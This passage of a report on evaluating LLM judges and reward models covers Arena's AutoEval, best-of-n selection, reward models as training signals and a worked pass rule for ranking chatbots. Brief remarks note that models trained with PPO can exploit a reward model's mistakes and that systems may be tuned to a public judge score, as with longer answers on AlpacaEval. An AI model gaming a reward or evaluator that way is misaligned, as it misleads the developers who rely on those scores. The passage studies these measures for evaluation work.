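3. The reward model scores both responses, and a formula converts the difference into a probability. Scores of 2.0 and 1.5, for example, would give the first response a 62% chance, which counts as 0.62 of a win.
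4. Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes on all the other systems and calculates the usual Arena score.

The human votes in the last step fix the positions of the existing systems. The new system's position relative to them depends entirely on the reward model, so a bias towards the new system's style would raise its score. To guard against this, Arena updates the score once enough people have voted.

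Arena reports that the reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 do when prompted as judges. It doesn't say whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If a prompted judge were 65% accurate, the reward model would be 73–75% accurate under the first reading and 70–72% under the second. Arena says the prompted judges do worse because its requests are hard, the competing responses are often close, and such judges struggle with the final choice. The reward model also had an advantage because it was trained on millions of examples of what Arena's visitors like, which has little to do with judging quality.

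To test the rankings, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored every system released after that. The rank correlation with live voting was above 0.98. A correlation that high is easier to reach when the new systems differ widely in quality, so Arena's results on pairs of systems are more informative. Among more than 40 systems, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Live voting can't separate systems less than 5 points apart either. If these are points on Arena's usual scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of battles. AutoEval is therefore far more precise than Kargi and Salinas's method, though they used prompted judges and calibrated them with far fewer votes.

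This is strong evidence that the reward model can predict how Arena's visitors will rank systems that weren't in its training data, at least for about three months after that data ends. It may become less accurate later. Arena says that visitors' expectations change and that the differences between leading systems are getting subtler, so the model has to keep learning from recent votes. The developers of the tested systems also had no public AutoEval score to aim for. Once the score is public, some may train their systems to do well on it, as happened with AlpacaEval, where longer answers scored higher.

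The test provides no direct evidence about voters elsewhere. The training votes, test votes and requests all came from Arena, so learning a preference peculiar to its visitors would raise AutoEval's measured accuracy. For example, those visitors rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Staff at a hospital or law firm might disagree with Arena's visitors just as clearly.

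Such an organisation could still use a judge trained on Arena's votes if it also collected votes from its own staff on a random sample of their requests, covering each system it wants to compare. Prediction-powered inference could then use the staff's votes to correct the judge's average. If the staff's preferences correlate only weakly with the judge's verdicts, though, the organisation will need almost as many votes as it would without a judge.

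## How much agreement each use requires

A judge that matches 68% of human votes can be accurate enough for one use but not for another. A leaderboard averages thousands of verdicts, so many of the judge's errors can cancel out. Errors don't average out this way when a chatbot drafts four answers and shows the user the one its judge scores highest, because every request is a separate decision.

### Ranking distant and close systems

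For a ranking, the accuracy a judge needs depends on the gap between the systems and on the judge's bias. Suppose voters prefer the better of two systems in a share w of battles, and the judge's bias lowers that system's win rate by b. Rearranging the earlier formula for when bias reverses an order, the judge still puts the better system first only if its accuracy is above

1/2 + b / (2w − 1)

The last column of the table shows how many verdicts an unbiased judge with 68% accuracy needs for a 95% chance of the right order.

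| Voters prefer the better system | Accuracy needed, 1-point bias | Accuracy needed, 2-point bias | Verdicts needed at 68% accuracy, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 52.5% | 55% | 130 |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 520 |
| 55% | 60% | 70% | 2,100 |
| 52% | 75% | out of reach | 13,000 |

These figures assume that every mismatch with a vote is a random mistake by the judge. A judge that follows the majority of voters needs fewer verdicts and still works with more bias. Even so, the table suggests that almost any judge that beats chance and has no large bias can weed out clearly worse systems. It also suggests that, for a pair that voters split 55–45, removing one point of bias helps as much as adding ten points of accuracy.

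A judge's accuracy on very different systems is a poor guide to its accuracy on similar ones. Sood's figure of 84.6% came from 26 comparisons, and in 18 of them one system was deliberately unhelpful. The judge got all 18 right, but only four of the other eight, which were between more similar systems. That is the same as guessing. Eight comparisons are far too few to measure accuracy on similar systems, but they show how easy comparisons can inflate the overall score.

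Some decisions depend on the win rate as well as the order of the systems, such as a rule that a new version must beat the old one 55% of the time before release. *Causal Judge Evaluation* treats these as separate requirements because a judge can rank systems correctly but get their values wrong. In its experiments, 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. After the judge scores were calibrated with reference labels on 5% of the prompts, they put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. The labels came from GPT-5, and one of the five systems was deliberately unhelpful, so ranking close systems by human preference would be harder.

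### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to one request and a judge picks the one to use. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this on 5,000 Arena prompts with four answers each, all from Llama models. GPT-5, the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100. The measure of success was recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

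recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

If random picks average 0.70, the best answers average 0.80 and the judge's picks average 0.72, recovery is 20%.

Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for picking at random.

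Most of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts. Suppose all four answers to an easy question deserve about 90, and all four answers to a hard question deserve about 50. A judge that gives every answer to the easy question 85 and every answer to the hard question 60 will correlate well with the reference scores, but it can't choose between answers to either question. In this study, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts.

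For these data, recovering half the possible improvement would require a correlation of about 0.42 within prompts, and recovering three quarters would require about 0.76. Calibrating five judges' scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because a calibration curve that only rises can't change which answer has the highest score.

Comparing answers directly can work much better than scoring each one separately. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the judge recovered 21.1% of the possible improvement with separate scores and 61.2% with direct comparison, mainly because ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge compared every pair among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6%. These tests had only 100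 and 40 prompts, and the comparisons used at least twice as many tokens. A developer who plans to choose among four answers should therefore test the judge on sets of four.

GPT-5's 79.8% is nearly four times its recovery in the main experiment. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. The reference scores also probably didn't come from humans. They came with the data, and *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which seems to have used the same data, got its labels from GPT-5. If the reference scores did too, some of the gain from direct comparison could come from GPT-5's judgments matching its own labels. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the warning about overall correlation holds regardless of who supplied the labels.

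When Frick and colleagues used reward models to pick from up to 32 responses on programming tasks, many of the models did worse as the number of responses grew. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct program, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores highly.

### Supplying a training signal

A judge or reward model can also label the data that developers use to train a new model. Frick and colleagues tested which measures of a reward model predict the result:

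1. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena.
2. Each of nine reward models scored all the responses. For every prompt, its highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one.
3. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.
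4. In September 2024, Arena's visitors compared the nine copies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, without seeing names. They cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The table compares each reward model's earlier results on PPE with the Arena score of the model it helped to train. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 1,178, and the margins of error are about 10 points.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Kendall's tau | Trained model's score |
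|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1,189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1,176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1,173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1,172 |

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the trained models' scores, with a correlation of 0.71 across these nine reward models. Kendall's tau had a correlation of 0.06 and Spearman's rho −0.05, so how well a reward model ranked systems barely predicted how useful it was for training. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the best tau of the nine, but the model trained on its labels did no better than the original Llama.

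That makes sense, because the two tasks require different abilities. A reward model can rank systems well if it prefers the stronger systems' answers on average. To label training data, it has to find the best of 16 answers that one small model wrote to the same prompt, which is much closer to best-of-n selection.

Nine models are too few to establish that accuracy is the better predictor. Accuracy's correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.9, and tau's correlation of 0.06 has one of about −0.6 to 0.7. Without Skywork-Gemma-27B, tau's correlation rises to 0.27. The experiment also used only one base model, and both the accuracy test and the final votes came from Arena. Frick and colleagues add that other training methods may need different qualities in a reward model. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas in proximal policy optimization (PPO) the model keeps writing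 new ones as it learns, which gives it more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Frick and colleagues got the best predictions, with a correlation of up to 0.80, by focusing on each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average. Their explanation is that a model in training can exploit a weakness in any category.

Later work suggests that extra accuracy eventually stops helping. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one correct response out of four. Eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on it, but the models trained with them using PPO all ended up between 59.5 and 60.7. The choice of base model mattered more. Results could be much worse if the reward model and the model in training came from different families, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score wasn't always the right choice.

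*R-Align* (2026) found a similar pattern for judges that write out their reasoning. Their accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 73% to 76% and correlated only 0.37 with training results. A stricter score that also reflected whether the judge's reasoning was sound correlated 0.95. A weak correlation is unsurprising when accuracies are so close together, but a judge that is right for the wrong reason on test pairs may still reward the wrong thing in training.

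Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model doesn't guarantee useful training. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to write responses that score above its average. Suppose a reward model ranks every answer correctly, but gives four plausible answers 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, and gives 0 to nonsense that the model in training almost never writes. That model learns slowly because its likely answers get nearly the same score. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores out can train it faster. The spread also depends on the model in training, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's typical answers but similar scores to another's.

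No accuracy figure is enough to approve a judge as a training signal. Developers can use accuracy on the model's own responses to discard weak judges, then try the rest in small training runs and have people compare the resulting models with the original.

### Choosing between judge configurations

Developers who want a better judge may have thousands of combinations of model, prompt and settings to choose from. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) searched 4,480, using seven open models, 80 prompts, four temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is), and a choice between showing the judge the responses in one order or in both.

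They selected judges by agreement with single human votes because Spearman's rho was too noisy. Using 6,500 judgments for each measure, they compared two sizes of the model Qwen2.5:

| | Agreement with votes | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48% ± 0.6 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% ± 0.6 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |

The values after ± are standard deviations. The larger model's advantage in agreement is clear, but the difference in rho could easily be chance. Every judgment is a separate observation of agreement, whereas all 6,500 together produce just one ranking of 26 systems. (The agreement figures are low because ties count as a third answer. Guessing would score 33%, and picking the longer response scored 42%.)

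Salinas and colleagues searched for the best judge configurations in stages. They tested every configuration on 400 battles, then the best 1,200 on 1,200 battles, and then the best 400 on 3,548. They estimate that the search cost about $2,000 and that evaluating every configuration with AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard would have cost about $2 million.

The judge with the highest agreement may not produce the best ranking. Of the three judges the researchers selected, the largest agreed with 49% of votes and had a rho of 0.86 on Arena-Hard's prompts, while the medium-sized one agreed with 47% and had a rho of 0.93. The difference in rho is within the margin of error, but Gao and colleagues also found that the judges with the best accuracy were not the ones that ranked best. In the search, judges with higher agreement tended to change their verdicts less when the responses swapped places. The researchers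 didn't test whether the search also selected judges that prefer long answers.

A sensible compromise is to use agreement to narrow thousands of judge configurations to a handful, and then compare the system rankings those produce. The final test needs new human votes, because part of the winning score in a search this large is due to luck. On 400 battles, chance alone moves a judge's agreement by about 2.5 points in either direction.

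### What kappa 0.6 and tau 0.8 rest on

Han and Kim's study of five judges used fixed thresholds, a kappa of 0.6 for single verdicts and a tau of 0.8 for rankings, but neither threshold follows from the judge's intended use.

The kappa mark matches a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which labels values above 0.6 "substantial" agreement, though they called its divisions arbitrary. If votes are split evenly between the first and second response, a kappa of 0.6 means an accuracy of 80%. But if voters pick the majority preference only 70% of the time, even a judge that always picks it has an accuracy of 70% and a kappa of 0.4, so it would fail a cut-off of 0.6. All 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested would fail on MT-Bench, even those that did very well on JudgeBench. Agreement between people on the same battles is a better standard.

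A tau of 0.8 means that one pair of systems in ten is in the wrong order. Whether that is acceptable depends on which pairs are reversed. If a judge ranks 20 systems perfectly except that it puts the voters' favourite last, it reverses 19 of 190 pairs, which gives a tau of 0.8. Another judge could get the same tau by reversing only pairs where voters had almost no preference.

With few systems, whether a judge reaches a tau of 0.8 can also depend on a single pair. Among Han and Kim's nine systems, three reversed pairs give a tau of 0.83 and four give 0.78. The human ranking is noisy too, so if the systems are close, even a second set of human votes might not reach 0.8 against the first. Researchers can estimate the attainable tau by splitting the human votes in half and calculating tau between the two rankings.

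Some cut-offs follow from the decision a judge is used for, but they apply only to that use. For example, untuned prediction-powered inference needs 75% accuracy on an evenly matched pair.

### A complete test for ranking new systems

Suppose a company wants a judge to rank new chatbots the way its users would. It cares about pairs that users would split 60–40 or wider, and it allows for a bias of up to 3 points. The formula at the start of this section then requires an accuracy of 1/2 + 0.03/0.20 = 65%.

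The company should test the judge on systems that played no part in choosing its prompt, calibrating it or training it. Splitting the battles at random isn't enough, because the same systems would appear in both halves. The company could then correct the judge's bias towards familiar systems without learning how the judge scores unfamiliar ones.

**Collect enough votes.** For an expected accuracy a and a margin of error m, the number of votes needed is

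n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

With an accuracy of 68% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.0009, or about 930 votes with a clear winner. More than a third of Arena votes have no clear winner, so the company would have to collect about 1,450 there.

If the judge matches 68% of the 930 votes, the interval runs from 65% to 71%, which just meets the requirement. A judge whose true accuracy is 68% would fall short about half the time by chance. It would need about 1,900 votes to have an 80% chance of passing.

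Accuracy should be reported by category because an average can hide a task on which the judge is nearly useless. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash judge conversations with several participants, and the models' kappa with human judgments was only 0.11 to 0.17. If the company's 930 votes cover four equally common categories, each has about 230 votes and a margin of error of 6 points. That is enough to detect a failure this large, but not a small weakness.

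The company should count how often the judge reverses users' preference between two similar systems. The 930 votes are too few to establish that preference when spread over all the pairs, because ten systems make 45 pairs and each gets about 21 votes. The company should therefore choose ten pairs that it expects users to split about 60–40 and collect 200 more votes on each, which gives an 80% chance of a clear human result per pair. Pairs split 55–45 would need about 800 votes each. The judge should decide at least 520 battles per pair, as in the table above, so that a reversal is unlikely to be noise. The company should report the results by the size of the gap between systems, as Arena did for AutoEval.

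The company can check the judge for bias by provider as Han and Kim did, by comparing the win rate users give each provider's systems with the win rate the judge gives them. With five equally common providers, each appears in about 370 of the 930 battles, and the margin of error is about 6 points. That is probably enough to detect a bias as large as GPT-6 Luna's, which favoured Anthropic's systems by 24.5 points. Confirming that a bias is below 3 points would take about 1,370 battles per provider. The close pairs provide some protection, because they can reveal a bias that reverses the order of two systems, whatever its cause.

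**Fix the pass rule in advance.** Before running the judge, the company writes down what counts as passing:

| Check | Votes | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out systems | 930 | Lower end of the 95% interval is at least 65% |
| Accuracy in each of four categories | The same 930, about 230 each | At least 60% in every category |
| Order of ten close pairs | 2,000 more, 200 per pair | No more than one reversal |
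| Bias towards each of five providers | The same 930, about 370 battles each | No more than 8 points either way |

The limit for providers is 8 points instead of 6 because five separate checks make a false alarm more likely. The third check allows at most one reversal, so a judge that orders 90% of such pairs correctly passes it 74% of the time, and one that orders 60% correctly passes it 5% of the time. These rates hold if the pairs are independent and the human results are correct.

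The company should also write down beforehand what it will do if the judge fails part of the test. If the judge fails only on the close pairs, for example, it can still screen out clearly worse systems, and people can decide between the rest. Without a written rule, the company may be tempted to discard an awkward result.
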